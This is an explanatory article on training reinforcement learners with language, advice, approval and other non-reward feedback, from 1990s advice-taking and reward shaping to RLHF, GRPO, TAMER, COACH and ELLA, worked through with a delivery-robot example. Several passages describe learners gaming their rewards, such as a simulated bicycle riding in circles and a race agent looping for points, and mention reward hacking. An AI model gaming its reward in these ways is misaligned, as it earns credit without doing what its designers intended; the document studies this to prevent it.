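# Reinforcement learning from language and multi-modal feedback

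## Kinds of feedback and where they enter training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes so that well-scored actions become more likely. People and programs can also supply more than a number. For example, a bystander can tell a robot what it did wrong, a compiler can print the line where a program failed, and a safety driver can grab the wheel. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to train on such signals alongside the reward. The practical question throughout is whether a correction makes a system safer but worse at its task, or improves both safety and performance.

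### Reward, policy and advantage

A delivery robot on a pavement illustrates the basic terms. Its *state* s_t is its situation at step t, including its position, its map and what its camera shows. Its *action* a_t is a steering command. The *policy* π(a | s) is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The *task reward* is the score for the assigned job, here 1 when the robot reaches the address and 0 otherwise. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards discounted. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

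In the same scheme, a language model's state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training on human preferences usually simplifies this by treating the whole response as one action, with one reward at the end and no discounting (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Most of the methods for language models climb the expected return J by following its gradient with respect to the network's weights θ:

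$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Moving the weights along the gradient of log π makes an action more likely. The *advantage* A_t is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average, so the update makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse ones less likely. In Lambert's derivation, the environment terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. The robot can therefore learn without a model of the pavement or the gradient of the reward. Subtracting an average from the return leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate much less noisy.

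That average has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question G times, a scorer rates each answer, and the group's own mean serves as the baseline:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

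Every token of answer i receives the same A_i. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. A later variant drops this step because the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert notes that without the division, a hard question on which only one of many answers succeeds counts for less, even though it may be the one most worth learning from.

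Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. Without the division, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then pushes down the probability of every token in a wrong answer with the same weight, including the tokens in correct steps before the error. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The signal still works when the model sometimes succeeds. With 64 answers per question, *DeepSeekMath* raised a model of 7 billion parameters from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But a score at the end does not locate the error, and it does not help on problems the model never solves. A written *critique*, feedback that identifies the error and often how to fix it, could in principle help with both.

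### What a preference score leaves out

For many tasks no program can compute a reward. No formula rates a letter of condolence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning the reward from people. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model*, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, then trains on those choices with the loss

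$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response outscores the rejected one. In the last stage the language model trains to maximize this learned score, minus a penalty for drifting from where it started. The penalty matters because the learned score only approximates what people want, and a model that pushes hard enough on an approximation finds its errors. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

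A comparison doesn't record the annotator's reason. Someone who rejects an answer because it gives a dangerous dose leaves the same record as someone who found it long-winded. The reward model has to infer from many pairs which feature mattered, and it can infer the wrong one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) addresses this by collecting a short written reason with each comparison. It keeps the comparison because language, though expressive, is often too vague to determine a reward by itself.

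Some reward models write an evaluation before giving a score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) objects that training usually wastes the evaluation by keeping only the score. When several qualities matter, they can be combined into a weighted sum, but *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that this invites *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what people intended. Its robot policies instead take each quality, named in ordinary words, as an input with its own score.

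### Who gives feedback, and in what form

*Non-reward feedback* is any signal about behaviour other than the task's own score. It can come from a person, a program or another model, and it can be text, speech, an image, a bodily signal or a takeover of the controls. People give all of these, for example by typing comments, calling out directions, sketching a better path on a camera image, frowning or taking the joystick. Programs mostly produce text, such as error messages, but a collision monitor that applies the brakes is also taking over the controls. Models mostly write critiques. A single event can produce both reward and non-reward feedback. For example, when a test suite runs, the pass or fail result can serve as the task reward, while the printed error is feedback.

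Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and identified nine dimensions along which human feedback varies. They regard pairwise comparison as a very limited part of that space. An older scheme they discuss divides feedback into explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose; implicit feedback, such as a facial expression or talk not aimed at the machine; and multi-modal feedback, which combines types. They find the scheme too broad, and "multi-modal" in particular poorly defined. The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback is still useful, because a person who frowns near a robot may be reacting to something else.

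For language models the list is shorter. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) compares four conditions: no feedback, the output of running the model's code, a critique or score from a language model, and a verdict of correct or incorrect. These conditions differ in both how much information the learner gets and how far it can rely on that information. A page-long critique contains more detail than a one-bit verdict but may be wrong from the first line, whereas a verdict from a sound checker is nearly always right.

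### One comment, five routes

The delivery robot reaches the address and earns a task reward of 1, but on the way it passes close to a child, and the parent says, "You passed too close to the child." Training on the task reward alone would make the robot more likely to repeat everything it did on that trip, including passing that close. Suppose the robot has two options at this spot. Going straight always gets the parcel there in time, while taking a wide arc keeps clear of the child but gets it there in time on only 40% of trips.

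The most direct use of the comment is to turn it into a number and add it to the reward, which researchers call *reward shaping*. Somebody, or a language model standing in for somebody, reads "too close" as −0.5 and attaches it to the moment of the pass. Nothing else in the training has to change, and that is the attraction. The difficulty is the exchange rate. Going straight now earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the arc earns 0.4 on average, and a well-trained robot carries on passing close to children. (A special kind, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, which is no use when the best policy is the thing to correct.)

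*Policy shaping* leaves the reward alone and changes the action probabilities. A common form multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability, estimated from the feedback, that the action is right, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy goes straight with probability 0.9 and takes the arc with probability 0.1, while the parent's comment suggests that going straight is right with probability 0.1 and taking the arc with probability 0.9. The two products are equal, so the robot now takes each option half the time. This method avoids having to set a penalty for a near miss relative to the reward for parcels, but someone must still decide how far to trust the parent. If training continues on the task reward, it will also still push the policy towards the straight line.

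If the robot's policy accepts text, a third option is to add the comment to its input, have it plan the trip again, and train the original policy to produce that *revised attempt* without the comment. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) develops a method like this for language models, based on the observation that a critique often turns a wrong first answer into a right second one. The model generates the second answers with the feedback in its prompt, but the policy being trained sees only the question. An importance-sampling correction weights each second answer by its probability given the question alone, divided by its probability given the feedback as well, so that second attempts yield an unbiased gradient for the first. (A related method, the *self-teacher*, trains on the feedback-informed model's token probabilities.) The revised attempt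 may follow a path that was in neither of the two options, such as crossing the road twenty metres earlier, which keeps clear of the child and still arrives in time. Trial and error might have taken a very long time to find that path. The revision can also be bad. For example, the robot might respond to the comment by refusing to leave the depot, so it helps to check revised attempts against the task reward before training on them.

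The comment can also serve as something to predict. Here the network gets a second job, guessing from the state and the actions what the person will say, and training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}(\theta) - \alpha \log q_\theta(\text{comment} \mid \text{states, actions})$$

with q_θ the network's probability for the comment and α the weight on this *auxiliary loss*. To predict "too close" the network has to represent where the child is, and since the policy shares its inner layers, that information becomes available for steering. Nothing obliges the policy to use it. A network could forecast the complaint perfectly and pass the child at the same distance.

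Last, the comment can define a *cost*, a second number that counts harm separately from reward. Let C be the number of passes within a metre of a person on one trip, R the return, and d the most that the operator will accept on average. Training then solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$$

Algorithms usually work with its Lagrangian form, which moves the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ:

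$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d\big)$$

For any fixed λ, this is the same as the added reward, with a penalty of λ per close pass, but here λ changes during training. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. With d at 0.1, the limit is one close pass in ten trips. A penalty of 0.5 was too small to change anything, so λ rises past it and settles at 0.6, where the straight path and the arc are worth the same, and the robot goes straight on a tenth of its trips. The operator chose a rate of near misses, which is easier to defend in public than an exchange rate between near misses and reward, but arrivals in time fall from 100% to 46%. The limit also holds only on average and only once training has settled. C still counts only what the one-metre rule counts, so if the parent meant that the robot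 was going too fast, C measures the wrong thing.

With only the two options available, safety and punctuality trade off, whatever the penalty or limit. Both can improve only if the policy finds a better path. Language can sometimes describe such a path before the robot has found it, while a numerical score can only reward it afterwards. This is the best reason to expect that language might help a learner in a way that a second score cannot.

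### When language enters

The same sentence can have quite different effects depending on when the system receives it, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey around this distinction. Language can define the task before any policy runs, by fixing the goal, what the agent perceives, what it can do or what earns reward. An operator does this by writing "keep a metre from pedestrians" into the robot's specification. Language can also guide a single attempt without changing the model's weights, as when a parent shouts "move over!" Or it can enter training and change the weights, which affects all later behaviour, as when the robot is trained on the parent's comment. This third use is the main subject here.

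The survey gives the example of a coding agent that uses feedback in all of these ways. A bug report and the project's tests set its task, error messages guide its revisions of a patch, and its developers later fine-tune the model on the successes and failures they collected. Guidance can be effective without training. The survey cites a self-reflecting agent from 2023 that solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The boundary between guidance and training is not sharp, since an agent that stores written lessons can use them in later attempts with no change to its weights, and Tayal and colleagues call their scheme a lens rather than a strict partition. The scheme also covers only language, so it leaves out feedback such as facial expressions and joystick input.

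In their survey, Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they preserve. Some methods train the model with the full critique in view. Others preserve less, using feedback only to select which of the model's own answers to keep as training examples, or reducing it to a score for each step of reasoning. Preference comparisons preserve the least, because they reduce feedback to a single number. Tayal and colleagues credit "richer supervision" for the fact that InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-3, with 175 billion, yet InstructGPT learned from preference comparisons, the most compressed signal on their scale. A single number evidently carries enough information to train on, so the case for keeping the words has to rest on direct comparisons between methods. The survey also warns that a model trained on full critiques may learn to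 obey them even when they are mistaken. Nobody has yet shown in general when verbal feedback reduces the number of attempts a learner needs or gives it a better policy at the end.

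## Advice and approval combined with reward, 1996 to 2017

Long before language models, researchers had to decide how much a learner should rely on what a person tells it and how much on its own rewards. Their learners were small, and many played simple video games. The feedback was also crude, either a rule in a toy programming language or a button press for good or bad. Most of today's methods for combining feedback with reward go back to this work, as do several of their known problems.

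### Advice as a first guess

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, built a learner that an observer could advise at any point in training. Underneath was *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. When the learner takes a step, receives reward r and lands in state s', it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen:

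$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The learner usually picks the action with the highest Q. In Maclin and Shavlik's version, a small neural network computed the Q values from sensor readings, with one output for each action.

One piece of advice was, in effect, to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north (Nandivada, 2000, *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, lecture slides on an earlier version of the work). A compiler turned such a rule into extra hidden units in the network. One unit takes the two conditions as inputs and switches on only when both hold. With a weight of 4 on each condition and a threshold of 6, for instance, its output is σ(8 − 6) = 0.88 when both hold and σ(4 − 6) = 0.12 when only one does. A strong connection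 from this unit to the "move east" output raises the value of moving east when both conditions hold. The second move requires memory, so another unit receives a record of the previous step and raises the value of moving north once the learner has moved east.

After that, the new units are ordinary parts of the network. If moving east keeps ending badly, the bracketed term in the update is negative, so the connection weakens and the advice eventually stops having any effect. Nandivada calls this "washing out" in the slides.

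In the experiment that Nandivada reports, the learners trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for 2,000 more. Their average total reward was between 1.72 and 2.01, depending on the advice. Learners that trained for 3,000 episodes without advice averaged 1.32. Advice about eliminating enemies raised captures per game from 0.15 to 0.44. Advice about being surrounded lengthened survival from 32.7 actions to 46.2, although it brought the smallest gain in total reward. It made little difference whether the advice came at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000.

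Survival and reward rose together under all four sets of advice. This is weak evidence that corrections can improve safety and performance at once, because the game's reward already favoured staying alive. With the advice, the learner only picked up sooner what it would have learned from the reward anyway. Maclin and Shavlik also claim their gains only for good advice.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

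Writing a bonus takes much less work than compiling rules into a network. In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen tried one on a simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes how the learner first learned to keep the bicycle upright. At each step it received the tilt of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and their rates of change, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

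In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a bicycle to balance while steering to a particular place. A bicycle that starts out moving at random rarely reaches the destination, so it rarely learns anything from a reward given there. They therefore rewarded it for riding towards the goal. Because they did not penalize it for riding away, it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

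Riding in circles earns reward on every lap. If the goal is far off and the radius is 30 metres, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and earns the bonus, and the other half takes it the same distance away without penalty. Retellings often place the goal in the middle of the circles, but the original passage, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), puts the starting point there.

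### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Klassen's slides simplify the bicycle problem to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move along the row has a reward of -1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. If every move to the right along the row also gets a bonus of 3, moving right gives 2 and moving left still gives -1, so one step right and one step back give a net reward of 1. A learner with no time limit can repeat those two steps forever, so it has no reason to reach the goal.

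Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the repair. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the learner for the change in potential from one state to the next:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's row there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, with 9 again at the goal. A move to the right still earns an extra 3, but a move to the left now costs an extra 3. The totals for a learner that starts at the left-hand end are:

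| Route | No bonus | +3 for each move right | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step right and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten such detours, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, dawdling pays. With the potential-based one, each detour costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

This holds in general because the sum telescopes. Add up the discounted bonuses along an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

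$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\Big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the terms for the start, which the learner cannot choose, and the end remain. The end term disappears if final states have potential 0, or if the attempt goes on indefinitely with γ below 1. (In the row, the goal has potential 9, but every finished route ends there, so every route gains the same 9.) The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. The condition on final states matters in practice when an attempt can end either at the goal or in a ditch. If the ditch has a high potential because it is close to the goal, the bonus rewards the learner for crashing.

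Equivalently, the best achievable Q-value of each action changes from Q\*(s, a) to Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the order of the actions does not change.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Intuitively, in the undiscounted case, the bonuses around any loop must add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterized the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), a language-based version of shaping, uses another method to keep bonuses from favoring a worse policy. It gives each bonus at most once per attempt and subtracts the bonuses if the attempt succeeds.

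The theorem holds for any potential, including useless ones. The ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, because the learner then needs to look only one step ahead. Designers don't know this function before training, so they approximate it. For a grid on which a move goes as intended 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of -1, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is a reasonable estimate of the best return.

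Four years later, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that the shaping bonus has the same effect as changing a learner's starting Q-values. Suppose one Q-learner receives the bonus, while another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values, and both have the same experiences. The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) enter the first learner's updates through the reward and the second's through the starting values, so both make the same corrections at every step. Since nearly all learners choose actions by the differences between Q-values, the two also behave identically. A potential is thus an initial estimate of which states are good, and experience revises it much as it revises Maclin and Shavlik's hidden units.

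Wiewiora points out that a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach the goal even once, whereas optimistic values keep the search polynomial when actions have predictable effects. Starting values don't change which policy is best, so if that policy takes the delivery robot too close to the child, better starting values would at best help the robot learn it sooner.

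### Learning what a person approves of

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a problem similar to the bicycle's, in which a game-playing agent went in circles collecting reward instead of finishing a race. It suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback, where a person watches and marks what happens as good or bad, might have prevented this.

In the late 2000s, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal for each action in each state. People react late, so TAMER spreads each signal over the last few moments of behaviour rather than assigning it only to the latest action. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up approval over the future, as Q-learning does with reward, because Knox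 and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered each action's later consequences.

TAMER on its own ignores the task reward. In 2010 Knox and Stone therefore trained Ĥ first, froze it, and compared eight ways of feeding it to an ordinary reward learner. Some of them changed what the learner was paid, for example by replacing the reward r with r + βĤ(s, a), where β sets the weight of the person's opinion. Others left the reward and the learned values alone and intervened only at the moment of choice. *Action biasing* picks the action with the highest

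$$Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat{H}(s,a)$$

while Q itself continues to learn from the task reward only. *Control sharing* takes the action that Ĥ rates highest with probability β and otherwise lets Q decide. Four of the eight worked well enough for a second round on another task in 2012. Over the two studies, action biasing and control sharing came out ahead, and the pattern behind the ranking was that a method did better the more directly it acted on the choice of action and the less it disturbed the learning of values.

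Klassen's row of positions illustrates why this might be so. Suppose a trainer gives +3 approval for every move to the right and no feedback for moves to the left. If that approval is added to the reward, it acts like the bicycle's bonus, and the learner moves back and forth to keep collecting it. If the approval is instead used as a bias with β = 1, it does not accumulate, so the learner gains nothing by collecting it repeatedly. Every Q starts at 0, so the bias alone determines the learner's moves, and it goes straight to the goal on its first attempt. Once Q is accurate, moving right from the second position has a value of 98 and moving left has a value of 96, and the bias widens the gap to 101 against 96.

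The person's influence in these experiments faded as training went on, which suits a good teacher of a task that the reward describes correctly. The rate of fading has to be guessed, because good advice should fade slowly and bad advice quickly, and nobody knows beforehand whether the advice will be good. For corrections about safety, a more important limitation is that the purpose throughout was to earn more task reward. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) make the same observation about this whole family of methods in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*. If the trainer disapproves of something that the task reward favours, the disapproval affects the agent only until β has faded.

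### Approval as evidence about the right action

Tasrin and colleagues also object that people give inconsistent feedback and that these combinations make no allowance for it. In 2013 Shane Griffith and colleagues proposed *policy shaping*, which does. It treats each "right" or "wrong" from the trainer as evidence about whether an action is the correct one, and C is the probability that a given label is accurate.

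The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that before any feedback an action is as likely to be right as wrong, and that it then collects n₊ labels of "right" and n₋ of "wrong". If the action really is right, the probability of those labels is C^{n₊}(1 − C)^{n₋}. If it is not, the probability is (1 − C)^{n₊}C^{n₋}. Dividing one by the other leaves only the difference Δ = n₊ − n₋, and the probability that the action is right comes to

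$$P(a \text{ is right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C = 0.9 and two more approvals than disapprovals, this is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. Suppose there are two actions and the reward-trained policy gives the approved one a probability of 0.3. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.988 = 0.296 for the approved action and 0.7 × 0.012 = 0.009 for the other. After rescaling, the approved action has a probability of 0.296 / 0.305, or about 0.97.

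Two button presses have raised the action's probability from 0.3 to near-certainty. Part of the increase comes from assuming that only one action in a state is right, so that praise for one counts against the other. Without that assumption, the unlabelled action would keep its even odds of being right, and the approved one would end at only 0.46. The increase also depends on C, the probability that the trainer is right. If the trainer is right 60% of the time, the same two approvals raise the action only to 0.49, and if the trainer is right half the time, they correctly leave it at 0.3.

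This improves on β because anyone can estimate how often a trainer is right by checking a sample of the labels. In Griffith and colleagues' experiments with simulated trainers, policy shaping could beat the methods Knox and Stone had compared, and it still performed well when feedback was rare or often wrong.

But simulated trainers make independent mistakes, whereas people tend to repeat the same one. The formula counts ten identical errors as ten separate pieces of evidence. At C = 0.9, they multiply the odds in favour of the wrong action by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, and the reward-trained policy would have to favour the right action by at least those odds to outweigh them. Maclin and Shavlik's learner could unlearn a bad rule by trying it out, but a policy shaper in this position keeps following the mistaken feedback.

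### Approval depends on what the learner already does

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a person's feedback depends only on the action and the situation in which it was taken. In 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption by asking people to judge a simulated dog as it learned a task. People who had watched the dog do badly gave the same mediocre behaviour more approval than people who had watched it do well.

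Teachers will not find this surprising. Praise goes to improvement and dries up once good behaviour has become routine. MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the advantage behaves in just this way, because its baseline is the policy's own average. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore puts the person's signal f_t where the advantage goes in the policy gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

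If people's feedback tracks the advantage under their own idea of good behaviour, this update moves the policy towards a local optimum under that idea. The group used it to teach a physical robot several behaviours using approval and disapproval, with no task reward.

Adding a task reward takes some care. In the delivery robot example, the average task reward is 1 for going straight and 0.4 for the wide arc. Suppose the parent cares only about distance and values the arc at 1 and the straight line at 0. If the robot takes the arc with probability p, its policy averages p on the parent's scale. The parent's feedback is the value of the chosen path minus this average, which is 1 − p for an arc and −p for a straight pass. Early on, when p = 0.1, the feedback is +0.9 for an arc and −0.1 for a straight pass. Later, when p = 0.9, it is +0.1 and −0.9.

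Suppose a model averages all this feedback, with equal numbers of early and late trips, and adds the result to the reward. The robot mostly took the arc on late trips, when praise was faint, and mostly went straight on early trips, when blame was faint, so the averages are +0.18 for the arc and −0.18 for the straight line. The totals are then 0.58 for the arc and 0.82 for the straight line, so the robot passes close to the child. The parent's true preference, a gap of 1, would have outweighed the 0.6 in delivery reward that the robot loses by taking the arc.

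The problem comes from pooling feedback on different policies. Feedback collected entirely at p = 0.1, or entirely at p = 0.9, would have preserved the gap of 1. An advantage measured against one fixed policy equals the person's underlying reward plus a potential-based bonus, where the potential is that policy's expected return. By Ng and colleagues' theorem, such an advantage can safely be added.

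When the policy keeps changing, it is better to use each signal once, when it is given, and add it to the task's advantage instead of the task's reward. At p = 0.1, the arc's task advantage is −0.54, and the parent's +0.9 brings the sum to +0.36. At p = 0.9, the figures are −0.06 and +0.1, for a sum of +0.04. Both sums are positive, so training pushes towards the arc throughout. The result still depends on how much weight the parent's signal has relative to the task. At half weight, the parent's +0.9 becomes +0.45, the sum at p = 0.1 is −0.09, and the robot learns to go straight.

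The correction also fades once the person stops giving it. If the parent goes home when p has reached 0.9, only the arc's task advantage of −0.06 remains, and each further trip makes the robot slightly more likely to go straight.

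## Instructions and corrections in words, from 2018

A button press for approval needs little interpretation because it refers to whatever the learner has just done, but a sentence can refer to almost anything, such as a place, a later step or a move the learner never tried. To use a sentence, a system has to connect its words to states and actions, which researchers call *grounding*. Maclin and Shavlik avoided this problem by having advisers write in a small programming language. From 2018, researchers increasingly trained neural networks to make the connection. Some systems used sentences to help a learner earn a task reward that had already been defined. Others used sentences to work out what people wanted, which the delivery robot needs if its reward doesn't account for the child.

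### Instructions turned into bonuses

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys, and a learner rarely reaches a distant goal by chance. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) trained a network to estimate whether a learner's actions fit an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left", and rewarded the learner when the fit improved.

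To train the network, they cut recordings of people playing into 2,708 three-second clips and paid crowd workers to write instructions for them, which gave 6,870 descriptions after filtering. The network never receives the picture. It receives the sentence and the fraction of time spent on each of the game's 18 actions, and it learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. During play, it compares the action fractions so far, f_t, with the instruction. It outputs a probability p_R that the two are related and a probability p_U that they are not. The difference serves as a potential, and the learner gets a bonus for the change in it:

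$$\phi(f_t) = p_R(f_t) - p_U(f_t), \qquad R_{\text{lang}} = \gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1})$$

Suppose the instruction is "climb down the ladder" and one more press of "down" raises p_R from 0.60 to 0.65. The potential then rises from 0.2 to 0.3. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.097. The method multiplies this bonus by a weight λ and adds it to the task reward. Ng and colleagues' theorem shows that such a bonus does not change the best policy if the condition on final states holds, but the paper does not discuss that condition.

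Goyal and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks, each with a fixed start and a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. For every task they did 10 training runs with the task reward alone and 30 with language added, 10 for each of three instructions. They chose λ for each task using only the other 14. After 500,000 steps, learners with language had completed an average of 1,529 episodes, 69% more than the 903 completed without it, although the paper's summary gives the increase as 60%. Learning with language was significantly faster on 11 tasks, slower on one and no different on three. The final policies were significantly better on eight tasks and significantly worse on none.

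The bonus seems to work mainly by discouraging irrelevant actions. For the instruction "climb down the ladder", the network's output had a correlation of 0.07 with the "down" action and between −0.55 and −0.61 with the other common actions. The task that got worse involved jumping. People use "jump" for three actions (straight up, left and right), and the network never learned to separate them. The instructions were also unusually good advice, because crowd workers wrote them to describe a route Goyal and colleagues had already prepared.

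The network receives only actions, so it cannot use an instruction such as "avoid the skulls", which depends on where the skulls are. The method also suits a game whose rooms never change. Mirchandani and colleagues rebuilt the method as a baseline for ELLA in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds that rearranges its objects for every attempt, and it did not do well. When the red ball is somewhere new each time, the share of left turns is little help in judging whether the learner is heading for the ball.

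ELLA instead rewards the learner for finishing subtasks. For "put the red ball next to the blue box", going to the red ball is a useful step that people can easily recognize. One classifier predicts from the current observation whether the learner has completed a simple instruction such as "go to the red ball". A second learns during training whether that simple instruction is relevant to the main one. At first, every subtask is classified as relevant. Each time the learner succeeds, the system lists the subtasks completed along the way and keeps only those also in its earlier list for the same instruction. If the learner went to the red ball and a green key in one successful attempt, and to the red ball and a grey box in another, only the red ball remains.

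Only successful attempts forfeit their bonuses at the end. Failed ones keep theirs, because otherwise they would all return zero and give the learner nothing to go on. That leaves a danger that a learner might prefer collecting bonuses to finishing the task. Mirchandani and colleagues rule it out by limiting the size λ of each bonus:

$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma^{H} r_H}{|\mathcal{G}_\ell|}$$

Here H is the maximum length of an attempt, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment, and |G_ℓ| is the number of subtasks. The right-hand side is the smallest return a success can bring, divided by the largest number of bonuses a failure can collect, so even a failure that completes every subtask earns less than the latest possible success.

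In practice the limit can be very low. One of the test environments has 36 subtasks and at most 128 steps, with a discount of 0.99 and a reward for success that falls from 20 to 2 over the attempt. The limit is then 0.99¹²⁸ × 2 / 36, or about 0.015, compared with a success reward of up to 20. Some knowledge of the task raises the limit. If a good policy always finished within 40 steps and a room offered only five subtasks, it would be about 1.9.

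ELLA learned faster than its baselines in four of the six environments that Mirchandani and colleagues tried. It brought no gain in an environment where the subtasks were about as hard as the task itself. The gain was marginal in another with more than a million possible instructions, where the same instruction rarely came up twice and the lists of subtasks stayed noisy. They trained each method only three times in each environment, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. They used 15,000 positive and negative pairs for each kind of subtask to train the completion classifier, and could cut this to 2,000 without loss. Performance declined at 500, and at 100 the classifier was right only 66% of the time and the bonuses were too noisy to be useful.

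Both systems aim to preserve the best policy under the task reward, so neither would correct a delivery robot whose reward ignores the child.

### Advice and corrections that act on the policy

Tasrin and colleagues applied language to the choice of action instead, in the spirit of policy shaping. Their test was *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a road without being hit. They started from 1,935 examples in which people had explained why a particular move made sense in a particular situation. An image-captioning network trained on most of these writes a piece of advice for any frame of the game. One sample reads "moved left get better position next move forward get around tunnel". A second network takes the frame and the advice and gives each action a score, A_adv. An ordinary reward learner produces its own scores, A_exp, and the system combines the two:

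$$\pi = \text{softmax}\big(\alpha A_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha) A_{\text{exp}}\big)$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores were logarithms of probabilities, this would be the same as multiplying the two policies, with α setting the weight of each. Tasrin and colleagues lowered α by 0.2 every 2,000 episodes until about episode 6,000, and the learner played the last 4,500 episodes without advice.

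With frequent rewards for progress, the advice mostly gave a head start. The learner without it struggled to reach the goal for 3,000 episodes but later caught up. The advice made a much larger difference when the only rewards were +400 for reaching the goal and −20 for dying. The learner without advice found that it could avoid the cars and the penalty by standing still, and it stopped trying to cross. The advised learner reached the goal and continued to do so after the advice ended. In this small case, words improved the policy even though the reward already valued both crossing and staying alive.

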